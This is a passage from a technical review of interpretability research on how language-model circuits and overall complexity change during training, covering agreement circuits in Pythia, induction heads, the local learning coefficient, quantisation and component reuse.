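To see how the neurons were connected to these heads, Yao and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the twin sentence and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from that position at its original value. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the most important neurons before the verb position acted mainly through head 7 in layer 15. Over time, those below layer 13 came to act partly through both heads, and by the end they acted mainly through the head in layer 13. The model could therefore change which head carried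 the neurons' effect without replacing all the neurons.

At step 18,000, the new head got nearly all its number information directly from the subject, but by the end of training, about a third of what it collected from the subject and the preposition came from the latter. The highest neuron scores at the preposition and at the verb position also rose many times over between step 2,000 and the end. Some of the computation had therefore spread to positions that the neuron count at the subject doesn't cover. The subject neurons still had to pass the 50% test, so the shrinkage there is real, but the whole mechanism may not have shrunk by the same factor.

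In the ten runs of Pythia-410M, the leading head changed in six and the top three changed in all ten. In eight runs, the leading head had a lower score at the end of training than at step 2,000. In seed 8, it fell from 85% to 49%. Agreement had become more concentrated in a few neurons at the subject word but less dependent on any one head.

### The final circuit in Pythia-1B

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They took candidates from their ranking, added a few from another method, and dropped three because removing them made almost no difference. Ten of the neurons are at the subject word, in layers 1 to 12. They activate strongly for plural nouns and stay near zero for singular nouns and non-nouns. The head in layer 13 carries the result to the verb position, where eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the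 scores of the verbs.

This circuit is 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Yao and colleagues also tested the same head with every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, and measured 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency. The head alone reaches 67% and 68%, so the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points. The earlier set of 31 neurons had to reach 50% without any head and covered only the subject word, so the 18 neurons aren't a further reduction of that set.

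A single direction in the head's output carries most of the information. The head outputs 256 numbers at the verb position, and replacing just one combination of them affects agreement about as much as replacing them all.

The circuit is less efficient than its size suggests. Five of the eight neurons at the verb position lower the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating all five raises that preference by 25%. Whatever shrank the circuit didn't remove these neurons, and Yao and colleagues kept them in it because they wanted to represent the model's mechanism, including the parts that work against the correct answer.

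The circuit also works on sentences other than those used to find it. It is 82% sufficient on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, and about as good on subjects and verbs that weren't in the original test. Its sufficiency drops to 42% when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons at the verb position may be specific to predictions that directly follow a noun.

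Yao and colleagues don't present this circuit as the complete mechanism. It leaves out the second head in layer 15 and the neurons at the preposition, which both carry some of the signal, and the first MLP block, which may first compute whether the subject is singular or plural. Ablating that block at the subject word damages the model's predictions so broadly that its specific role in agreement is hard to measure. Yao and colleagues built this circuit only for the last checkpoint, so there is no equivalent early circuit to compare it with.

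### Possible causes

Yao and colleagues suggest, but do not test, an explanation for the shrinkage: the first circuit forms somewhat by chance from features that happen to help with agreement, then serves as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one. The overlap between successive sets fits this idea. One test would be to ablate the neurons that later drop out of the circuit, from early in training onwards, and see whether the small circuit still forms.

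Weight decay seems too slow to fully explain the shrinkage. At the common settings described earlier, it takes about 23,000 steps to halve a weight that receives no gradient. Most of these circuits did most of their shrinking between steps 2,000 and 18,000. Over those 16,000 steps, decay at that rate would have reduced such a weight by less than 40%. If Pythia's settings were similar, the gradient probably caused much of the shrinkage, by strengthening some neurons or by changing what others responded to.

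Competition for capacity is another possible explanation. It could shrink individual circuits even as the network as a whole became more complex, as measurements of whole Pythia models suggest it does. None of these runs varied the amount of weight decay or the mixture of training text, which researchers would need to do to test either explanation.

### Four tasks with no clear trend in size

Subject-verb agreement was also one of four tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied across checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The others were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and completing a range of years. In the last task, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. At each checkpoint, they counted the attention heads and MLP blocks in the smallest circuit they found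 that passed their 80% threshold.

Some circuits stayed about the same size and others fluctuated considerably, with no clear pattern by model or task. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and average circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share the same role in larger models.

The circuit's algorithm changed less during training than its size did. At the end of training, Pythia-160M performs indirect object identification using several groups of attention heads. Given "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", some heads detect that "Tom" is repeated. Others pass this information to the end of the prompt, and the last group uses it to copy "Anna", or lowers the score of "Tom" because that name has already appeared twice.

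Tigges and colleagues then identified the heads that filled each role at earlier checkpoints and in larger models. For each step of the algorithm, they measured the share of the total effect that ran through those heads. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, and did not change dramatically once the circuit had formed.

Individual heads changed much more. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, a head that predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function just as another head gained it. The model's performance stayed level because other heads compensated.

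The shares measure how well one known algorithm accounts for the behaviour at each checkpoint. They would fall if unfamiliar components took over, so the fact that they stayed stable is good evidence that the algorithm persisted. But two circuits can implement the same algorithm with very different numbers of neurons, so this result is compatible with the shrinkage that Yao and colleagues found.

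### Whether the unit explains the difference

Both teams studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia models, so their results probably differ because they measured size differently. Counting whole blocks can miss a drop in the number of neurons. For example, the hand-built circuit's 18 neurons are spread over nine blocks, so counting whole components would give nine of the model's 16 MLP blocks and one head.

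Measurements of heads in Pythia-410M support this explanation. In the runs where the neuron sets shrank, the leading head usually became less dominant, so a researcher who counted only heads would have had little reason to report shrinkage.

The studies differ in more than the unit they count. Tigges and colleagues searched the whole model, used a threshold of 80% instead of 50%, and measured performance by the difference between the verbs' probabilities instead of their log probabilities. They also ranked edges but reported the number of heads and blocks that those edges connected, so a circuit could lose many edges without becoming smaller by their count. The higher threshold alone could hide a trend, as it did in the earlier invented example. Separating these explanations would require counting neurons and blocks at the same checkpoints with the same threshold.

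How much of a model counts as used also depends on what the researcher wants to preserve. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied seven models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B and three models that fill in missing words rather than predicting the next one. They split the activations at a given layer into directions, about half as many as there are numbers in the layer's activation vector. They then trained a mask that could reduce or remove each direction, with a penalty on how much it kept.

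Masks trained to reconstruct the layer's activations kept 73.0% of the available directions, while masks trained to preserve the model's predictions kept only 6.6%. In a layer of 2,048 numbers, that is equivalent to about 68 directions. The smaller masks lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, even though the activations they produced barely resembled the originals. These figures are medians over all checkpoints, layers and ways of splitting the activations, so they don't measure change during training. But they imply that a study of how well activations can be reconstructed could miss most of the sparsity in what the model uses.

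### Induction heads in three models

Counts of attention heads in other models show a pattern similar to the one Tigges and colleagues found. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined induction in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Induction means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier, an induction head helps the model predict B when A appears again.

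Xu fed the models sequences of random tokens and counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave the relevant earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as an average one. By this measure, the circuits reached 3 to 6 heads within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens. They then stayed the same size or shrank slightly over training runs of 300 billion to 5 trillion tokens, though a circuit of six heads has little room to get smaller. With a much looser threshold, the count in Pythia 1B rose from 20 heads at step 1,000 to 33 at step 5,000 and 43 at step 80,000, then fell to 33 by the end of training.

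The small circuits changed less in size than in which heads they contained. Only about a third of the heads that appeared in either the first or the final circuit appeared in both. In OLMoE, the two heads that were strongest early on gave the relevant token about 160 times the average attention at that point, but no more than three times the average at the end of training. In OLMo 1B, the overlap was low because the circuit gained heads and lost none.

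Xu also ablated groups of the heads that had dropped out. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains, and no longer contributed to induction. Others had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, which is one of the steps in induction, and the model still depended on them. Counting heads by their attention patterns makes the circuit look smaller than it is, because the count leaves out heads that now contribute in a different way.

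Attention sinks themselves never dropped out, and their number rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B and from 11 to 202 of the 256 heads in OLMo 1B. A circuit that shrinks because its heads become sinks is at least clearly losing components, but Xu tested this only on random sequences, and the same heads may do something else on ordinary text.

### Circuits for newly learned facts

A circuit can also become more concentrated without losing any components. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four existing models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, city, university, subject and employer. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, all with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer. At each checkpoint, the researchers scored every edge for its importance in recalling these facts and kept a fixed number of the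 highest-scoring edges.

Because the number of edges was fixed, they measured concentration by entropy instead:

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)$$

Here $P(e)$ is edge $e$'s share of the circuit's total importance. In GPT-2 Small the circuit always had about 8,000 edges, a quarter of the model's total. If all of them were equally important, the entropy would be 9.0. If 80 edges shared half the importance equally and the others shared the rest equally, the entropy would fall to 7.4, the same as for a circuit of about 1,600 equally important edges.

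Entropy fell steadily in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came after seven epochs (passes through the training data) in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium and one in the other two. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a change from forming a circuit to optimising it. They also took sets of edges from different checkpoints of GPT-2 Small and tested each set at the other checkpoints. Sets from after the slowdown eventually performed 54% better, on average, than sets from before it.

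This concentration resembles Yao and colleagues' finding that 16 neurons came to account for a larger share of agreement, but it is weaker evidence of compression. The agreement circuits shrank after the models had learned the task. The models that Ou and colleagues trained didn't know the invented facts at the start, and their recall kept improving as the entropy fell. Some of the fall may simply reflect the models acquiring a mechanism for recalling the facts.

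In a later study, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) found instead that circuit edges kept changing during continued pretraining. They trained models on updated versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages but analysed circuits only in Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts that asked for a country's current head of state. They kept 50,000 edges in the circuit at every checkpoint. Most of the original circuit's edges had been replaced after one epoch, and the overlap with that circuit kept falling. The circuits' performance rose and fell from epoch to epoch, and Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training didn't strengthen a stable set of edges.

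The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Ou and colleagues found that circuits grew more similar to the final circuit, while Mousavi and colleagues found that they grew less similar to the original one. Both would happen if a circuit moved steadily from one set of edges to another. The mechanism may also have changed less than the edges did, because circuits with few edges in common can perform the same task equally well.

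The models still differed in how well they learned. Recall improved throughout training in Ou and colleagues' models but was unstable in Mousavi and colleagues'. When Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 epochs on just the main pages, its score for recalling facts peaked at about 37% within five epochs and then fell to between 20% and 23%, while its loss on the text stayed low. The type of fact may matter, since updated pages can contradict what a model already knows and invented biographies don't. The training method may also matter, because Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, freezing the original weights and training small additions to the attention heads, so any rewiring had to start in those heads.

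### Which circuits shrink

Only one of these studies found a large, widespread fall in the number of components:

| Study | Behaviour | Models | What was counted | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Subject-verb agreement | Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M | Neurons at the subject word | Smaller in all 11 runs, with regrowth in five |
| Tigges and colleagues | Agreement, indirect objects, pronouns, year ranges | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Heads and MLP blocks | No clear trend |
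| Xu | Induction | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Heads | Flat or slightly smaller after an early peak |
| Ou and colleagues | Recall of invented facts | GPT-2 Small and Medium, TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 | A fixed number of edges | Not measurable, but importance became concentrated |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Recall of heads of state | Llama 3.2 1B | A fixed number of edges | Not measurable, but most edges changed |

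The first three studies all include Pythia models, so the choice of model family can't explain their different results. The unit used to measure circuit size might, because only the study that counted neurons found substantial shrinkage. But that study covered only one grammatical rule, agreement in English, which depends on one bit of information and so may need unusually few neurons. Counting neurons for indirect object identification at the same Pythia checkpoints would show whether agreement is a special case.

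## Whether the network as a whole becomes simpler

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B shrank to a few dozen neurons, but the rest of the network may not have changed in the same way. Whether a whole network becomes simpler seems to depend on the task. Small networks that grok arithmetic become more complex as they memorise, then simpler as they generalise. Language models seem to become more complex over much of their training, at least by measures based on their weights.

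### Compressing a network that groks

Compressing a file of a network's weights gives very little information about the network's description length, because most of the digits are random leftovers from the starting weights and from noise during training, and random digits don't compress. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* on networks that learned modular arithmetic, and the compressed file size hardly changed during training.

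Their solution is to throw away unimportant detail first, as JPEG compression does with images. Any weight matrix $M$ is a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers $u_i$ multiplied by a row $v_i^\top$:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. DeMoss and colleagues keep only the strongest patterns. Storing ten patterns from a 128 by 512 matrix takes 6,400 numbers, compared with 65,536 for the full matrix. They then round the remaining numbers to multiples of some step size. If the training loss changes by less than a tolerance $\epsilon$, they accept the simplified network and compress it with bzip2, a standard program. They search over cut-offs and step sizes to find the smallest acceptable file. Its size is an upper limit on the description length, because a better method might find a shorter description, but it is 30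 to 40 times smaller than the limits from simpler methods.

They applied this to transformers with one or two layers that learned to add, subtract, multiply or divide modulo 113. The estimated description length rose as the networks memorised the training examples and fell as they generalised. Longer training alone was not enough to simplify the networks. In those trained without any regularisation, the estimated description length rose and stayed high, and they never generalised.

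The main results used a tolerance of a loss of 1, which is generous. A network with a training loss near zero could meet it even if simplifying the network reduced the typical probability of the right answer to 37%. But the same rise and fall appeared at other tolerances. Detecting the pattern also requires a fairly tight estimate. A cruder version, which only rounded the weights, gave estimates about twice as large and did not show the pattern in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone.

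Weight decay limits description length only indirectly. If a weight lies between 0 and 1 and its value matters in steps of 1/256, it can hold eight bits. Shrinking its range to a quarter removes only two of them, because the weight can still hold fine detail. DeMoss and colleagues therefore added random noise to the weights during training, which destroys any detail finer than the noise. They also penalised networks whose matrices used many patterns, so their training method directly encouraged some of the simplification they measured.

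### Fewer directions and fewer pieces

The quantity behind that last penalty is a matrix's effective rank, which is roughly the number of patterns that matter:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The sum is the same entropy that Ou and colleagues used for the edges of a circuit. Ten equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 10. If one has half the total strength and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective rank is 6.

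Effective rank also falls in networks that have no explicit penalty on it. Yunis (2026) reports this in a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that first appeared as a paper in 2024. The experiments used a closely related measure, the entropy divided by the number of singular values. In a transformer that learned modular addition and a 12-layer network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, this measure dropped across all the weight matrices just as the networks began to generalise. Without weight decay, which explicitly shrinks the weights, the addition network neither generalised nor lost rank. When trained on 90% of the data, however, it generalised and lost rank even without weight decay.

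In *Grokking as Simplification*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark measure a network's complexity by the function it computes. If each neuron applies a function $\sigma$ that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, the network computes a function made of straight pieces. For example, $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x)$ is the absolute value of $x$, which has two pieces. A network may need more pieces to fit scattered answers than to follow a simple rule. The paper's linear mapping number extends this count to other kinds of network.

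As the networks became simpler, test loss was linearly related to the linear mapping number, but its relationship with the weight norm was more complicated. In a network that learned XOR, the linear mapping number also showed a switch between two generalising solutions, but the norm did not. This fits the earlier finding that networks can grok while their total norm stays constant.

Grokking networks therefore become simpler by three quite different measures. This isn't very surprising, because a short rule covers every example in these tasks, which is not the case for the text that a language model reads.

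### The local learning coefficient

Researchers have tracked the complexity of language models mainly with the local learning coefficient (LLC). Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than that of the trained network. For small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Take a network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, measured from their trained values. If the loss rises by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc with an area of $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss rises by $w_1^2$ alone, they form a strip with a width of $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Cutting the tolerance to a hundredth reduces the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. The second network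 is simpler because $w_2$ can have any value.

When all $d$ weights matter as they do in the disc, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Neural networks have a lower $\lambda$ because many changes to their weights barely affect what they compute. Steepness alone does not change $\lambda$. If the loss rose by $100w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$, the disc's area would be a hundred times smaller at every tolerance, but $\lambda$ would still be 1.

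Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to the number of bits each weight needs. Rounding every weight to a grid with spacing $h$ divides the space of possible weights into cells of volume $h^d$. For the rounded network to stay within the tolerance, a cell should be no larger than the acceptable region, so $h^d \approx \epsilon^\lambda$. A weight needs about $\log_2(1/h)$ bits to specify its place on the grid, which gives

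$$b = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

bits per weight. With 1,000 weights, a tolerance of 1/1,024 and an LLC of 100, each weight needs one bit. If the LLC doubles, so does the number of bits. If every weight mattered fully, the LLC would be 500 and each weight would need five bits. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin region.

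The same theory suggests why more data could favour a more complex network. Suppose someone wants to send $n$ examples as briefly as possible by first sending a network and then using its predictions to encode the examples. If $L$ is the network's loss in bits per example, the message takes about

$$nL + \lambda \log_2 n$$

bits, ignoring smaller terms. Compare a simple network with a loss of 2.01 and an LLC of 100 to a complex one with a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 200. For 10,000 examples, the simple network gives the shorter message, at about 21,400 bits against 22,700. For a million examples the complex network wins by about 8,000 bits, because its small advantage on each example has added up.

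A grokking network trains on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, while a language model keeps receiving new text, so extra complexity can keep lowering the language model's loss by enough to justify it. The theory applies here only by analogy, because it describes ideal statistical learning from independent examples. Urdshals and colleagues note that the evidence that gradient descent makes a similar trade-off between loss and complexity is purely empirical.

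### Pythia models need more precision as they train

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights (quantisation) and looked for the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the increase in loss to 0.5.

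The LLC and the number of values needed both rose during training. Over part of training, a straight line relating the two accounted for 98% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.98$). The fit excludes some checkpoints, and it relates the LLC to the number of allowed values, whereas the formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of that number. Over a narrow range, these two relationships are hard to tell apart.

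The experiment can't test the formula's absolute values because the LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With an LLC of 500 and a billion weights, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5.

The low estimates may come from how researchers estimate the LLC. They let the weights wander around their trained values in noisy steps and record how much the loss rises on average:

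$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the trained weights}\big)$$

Urdshals and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by 3.3 on average. That is far more than the 0.5 they allowed for rounding, even though the LLC describes what happens at very small tolerances. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on such settings and are probably far from the true values, and they rely only on comparisons between checkpoints of the same model.

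Other ways of simplifying the models gave similar but less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues dropped the weakest patterns from some of the weight matrices, later checkpoints mostly had to keep more of their parameters, though the amount levelled off in the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random and briefly retrained the models, the results were too erratic to compare with the LLC.

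Yunis found that effective rank, by contrast, fell during training in nearly all the weight matrices of a small language model trained on Wikipedia articles, as well as in networks for images and speech. The models and data differ, but the measures could also give conflicting results within one model. Effective rank depends only on the relative strengths of the patterns, so if a few grow very strong, it falls even if the weak ones have become more useful. A language model may need those weak patterns for rare words and facts, and Yunis suggests that a low-rank solution may be impossible for language modeling.

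### The effect of the learning rate

Companies round the weights of language models to make them cheaper to run, but rounding lowers the models' quality. Kumar et al. (2024) and Ouyang et al. (2024) argued that this loss grows as models train on more data. We would expect this if the models were packing more information into the same number of weights.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes most of the effect to the learning rate, which developers usually lower as training proceeds. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from rounding its weights to four bits rose early, then changed little until the learning rate began to fall, when it rose sharply.

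To separate the two factors, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens. The damage rose sharply each time the learning rate fell, and it ended at a similar level regardless of how much text the model had seen. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a learning rate that stayed constant until near the end. With this schedule, the damage no longer grew with more data in the 160-million-parameter models, and it grew more slowly in models with 70 million parameters.

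Their explanation involves the shape of the loss around the trained weights. At a high learning rate, the weights take large steps and stay in regions where the loss rises gently in every direction. As the learning rate falls, they settle into steeper regions, where the same rounding error increases the loss more. In support of this, the measured total curvature of the loss stayed fairly level at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly when the rate fell. Averaging several checkpoints from the constant phase, which tends to find gentler regions, also gave better three-bit models than lowering the learning rate did.

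These results make the Pythia findings harder to interpret. Pythia's learning rate falls gradually after a short warm-up, so later checkpoints have been trained on more text and at a lower learning rate. Steepness could also affect both of the quantities that Urdshals and colleagues compared. The true LLC doesn't depend on steepness alone, but their estimate of it and the effect of rounding both depend on how much the loss rises when the weights move. The close fit between the estimate and the effect of rounding is therefore a less independent check on the LLC than they suggest.

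The increase in precision may still be a real increase in complexity. Large, noisy training steps blur the weights, much as the noise did in DeMoss and colleagues' training, and a falling learning rate lets the weights hold finer detail. Loss on new text also falls during this phase, so the model uses some of that detail. In that case, the description gets longer more because the weights can store more than because the model has read more. During SmolLM3's long phase at a constant learning rate, trillions of tokens of new text did little to increase the damage from rounding, which is evidence against a steady rise with data.

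### The information bottleneck

A network's activations could become simpler even as its weights become more complex. This is the subject of information bottleneck theory. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the output to predict and $Z$ the network's activations. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits that the activations reveal about the input, and $I(Y;Z)$ is the number they reveal about the output. An ideal representation minimises

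$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of a bit about the output relative to the cost of a bit about the input. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the LLC estimate.) A network that distinguishes cats from dogs, for instance, should discard the colour of the sofa. The theory predicts that training has two phases, one in which the network learns about the output and a slower one in which it discards irrelevant information about the input.

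Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017. Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression phase can come from the choice of activation function. The dispute arises partly because information is hard to measure in continuous activations. Two different inputs almost always produce slightly different activations, so the exact activations in principle identify the input. Researchers therefore sort the activations into bins and measure how much information the bins give about the input. If an activation function levels off at 1 and −1, growing weights push many activations into the outermost bins. The measured information then falls even though the network hasn't learned to ignore anything. Goldfeld and colleagues later also found that networks can generalise without such compression.

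In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in OLMo2 models. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the activations first gained information about both the preceding and the following text. As the loss levelled off, the 7-billion-parameter model began to lose information about the current token while keeping its information about the next one. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted away from the theoretical optimum.

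Conklin and colleagues conclude that smaller models struggle to compress, but the Pythia models showed the reverse. The 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model hadn't trained long enough, because Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model. The amount of training relative to a model's size may therefore matter more than its size alone.

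### What the estimate can detect

The strength of this evidence depends on how Conklin and colleagues estimated information. They scaled each activation vector to the same length and compared its direction with 100 random reference directions. For each vector, they then gave every reference direction a share, with larger shares for closer directions and all the shares adding up to 1. Averaging these shares over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy measures how widely the activations spread. The information about the current token is the entropy for all tokens together minus the average of the entropies calculated for each token separately.

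With 100 reference directions, the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, in any layer. Identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits, so the method couldn't register all the information about a token even if the model kept all of it. The finished models scored at most 15% of the 6.6-bit maximum, or about one bit. The estimate measures how much a token's activations cluster in particular directions, not all the information the network could recover about the token.

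Such an estimate can miss a lot of information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained a particular object. Simple classifiers they trained on the residual stream recovered the colours and number of background objects almost perfectly, although the question never mentioned them. The experiment doesn't show that the models used this information, and it examined them only after training. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves only what the next answer requires. In a language model, a detail that is useless for the next token may also matter several sentences later.

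The estimate also leaves out the lengths of the activation vectors and can't cover long passages. Conklin and colleagues labelled each position with at most four tokens of context, because longer sequences rarely recur. If a model replaced information about the current word with information about the whole paragraph, part of this change would look like compression. Their results give some sign of such a shift, since less of the measured information in the larger OLMo2 models is about single tokens and more is about short sequences.

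The claim that the models approach optimal compression needs a further assumption. Conklin and colleagues couldn't calculate the true optimum for language, so in its place they used a line on which each bit of information about the input yields one bit about the output. They note that the true optimum may require more information about the input than this.

The two phases are better supported. They appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and on two other collections of text. The activations do become more concentrated in some way, but the estimate can't show that the models have lost information about their input in the sense the theory requires.

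### Small circuits in a more complex network

A network can become more complex while its individual circuits shrink if it keeps adding circuits. Suppose a model starts with 100 circuits that each take 500 bits to describe, for a total of 50,000 bits. If it later has 5,000 circuits that each take 50 bits, the total has grown fivefold to 250,000 bits.

Competition for capacity could produce such a trade. Neurons that drop out of the agreement circuit might come to encode rare grammatical constructions, facts about particular people or memorised passages of text. Urdshals and colleagues point out that memorisation takes up much of a language model's capacity and may be irrelevant to any particular skill. A measure based on the loss over all text includes this memorised material, which a circuit search on agreement sentences leaves out.

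Shrinking circuits might explain part of the rise in precision. If many neurons contribute equally to a behaviour and their rounding errors are independent, the errors largely cancel out, and the relative error in the total is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. Going from 555 neurons to 31 would make the relative error about four times as large, so each weight would need roughly two more bits to keep the behaviour equally accurate. The circuit would still take far fewer bits in total, because it would have far fewer weights.

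None of these experiments counted a model's circuits, so the idea that language models store more of them is still an inference. Researchers could test part of it by rounding the weights at successive checkpoints and measuring the loss separately on agreement sentences and on ordinary text. Adding up the sizes of individual circuits would be less reliable because circuits can share neurons.

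## Reuse of the same components for different tasks and inputs

Circuits that share components take up less of a model than the sum of their sizes. Researchers use "reuse" for several kinds of sharing. A component can serve many inputs of one task, as the rotation circuit does when it handles every sum in modular addition. A component can also serve several tasks, such as copying a name in one prompt and a colour in another. A single neuron can also carry several unrelated features, which is called superposition.

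Reuse across inputs saves capacity by replacing a list of stored answers with one procedure. Reuse across tasks saves the network from building the same procedure twice. Superposition saves neurons even when the features are unrelated, as long as they are rarely active together.

### How superposition blurs a circuit

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature its own pattern of activation across both neurons:

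$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, a later component multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. When only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both appear at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together.

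A researcher looking for the circuit behind the second feature will find two neurons, although the network uses only one direction for it. Ablating both neurons also removes the other two features. Superposition can therefore make a circuit look larger than it is and seem to overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this by separating the features. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that task circuits contained 226 features on average, compared with 2,242 neurons, and that ablating either kind did similar damage. Much of the tenfold difference comes from how they selected the units. They kept the top 10% for each prompt, but considered only features whose activation differed between the prompt and its altered version. This left about 1,000 to 3,000 features to choose from per prompt, compared with about 24,000 neurons.

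### Heads shared between names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provided the best-known evidence that different tasks can share circuit components. An early worry about circuit research was that every task might have its own circuit, which would make a full set of circuits no easier to understand than the model itself. The paper compared indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium with a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

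They used path patching, a form of activation swapping in which a head's changed output reaches only chosen later components. The names circuit worked through the same steps as in Pythia-160M, and inhibition heads steered the copying heads (mover heads) away from the repeated name. The colours circuit was similar, but it detected a repeated object, and content gatherer heads steered the mover heads towards that object's colour.

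The two circuits had 32 attention heads between them, and 25 (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, the names task used three inhibition heads and one that lowers the score of the repeated name, and the colours task used three content gatherers.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues repaired the circuit by forcing the four heads specific to the names task to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% without introducing new mistakes.

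This rise is weak evidence by itself, because the repair gave the model information about which colours were wrong. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less, as expected from the names circuit, and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer. Repairing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore worked even in a task that doesn't normally benefit from it.

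Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the names task, so the 78% figure isn't typical of pairs of tasks in general. Completing a range of years used 18 components, only three of which were in the names circuit. Naming a country's capital used 16, four of which were in both the names and colours circuits. These counts include MLP blocks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 78%.

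The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer in each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, though several heads from the list for the names task still acted as mover heads in the colours task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use the same procedure without relying on the same components.

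### Consistency and specificity

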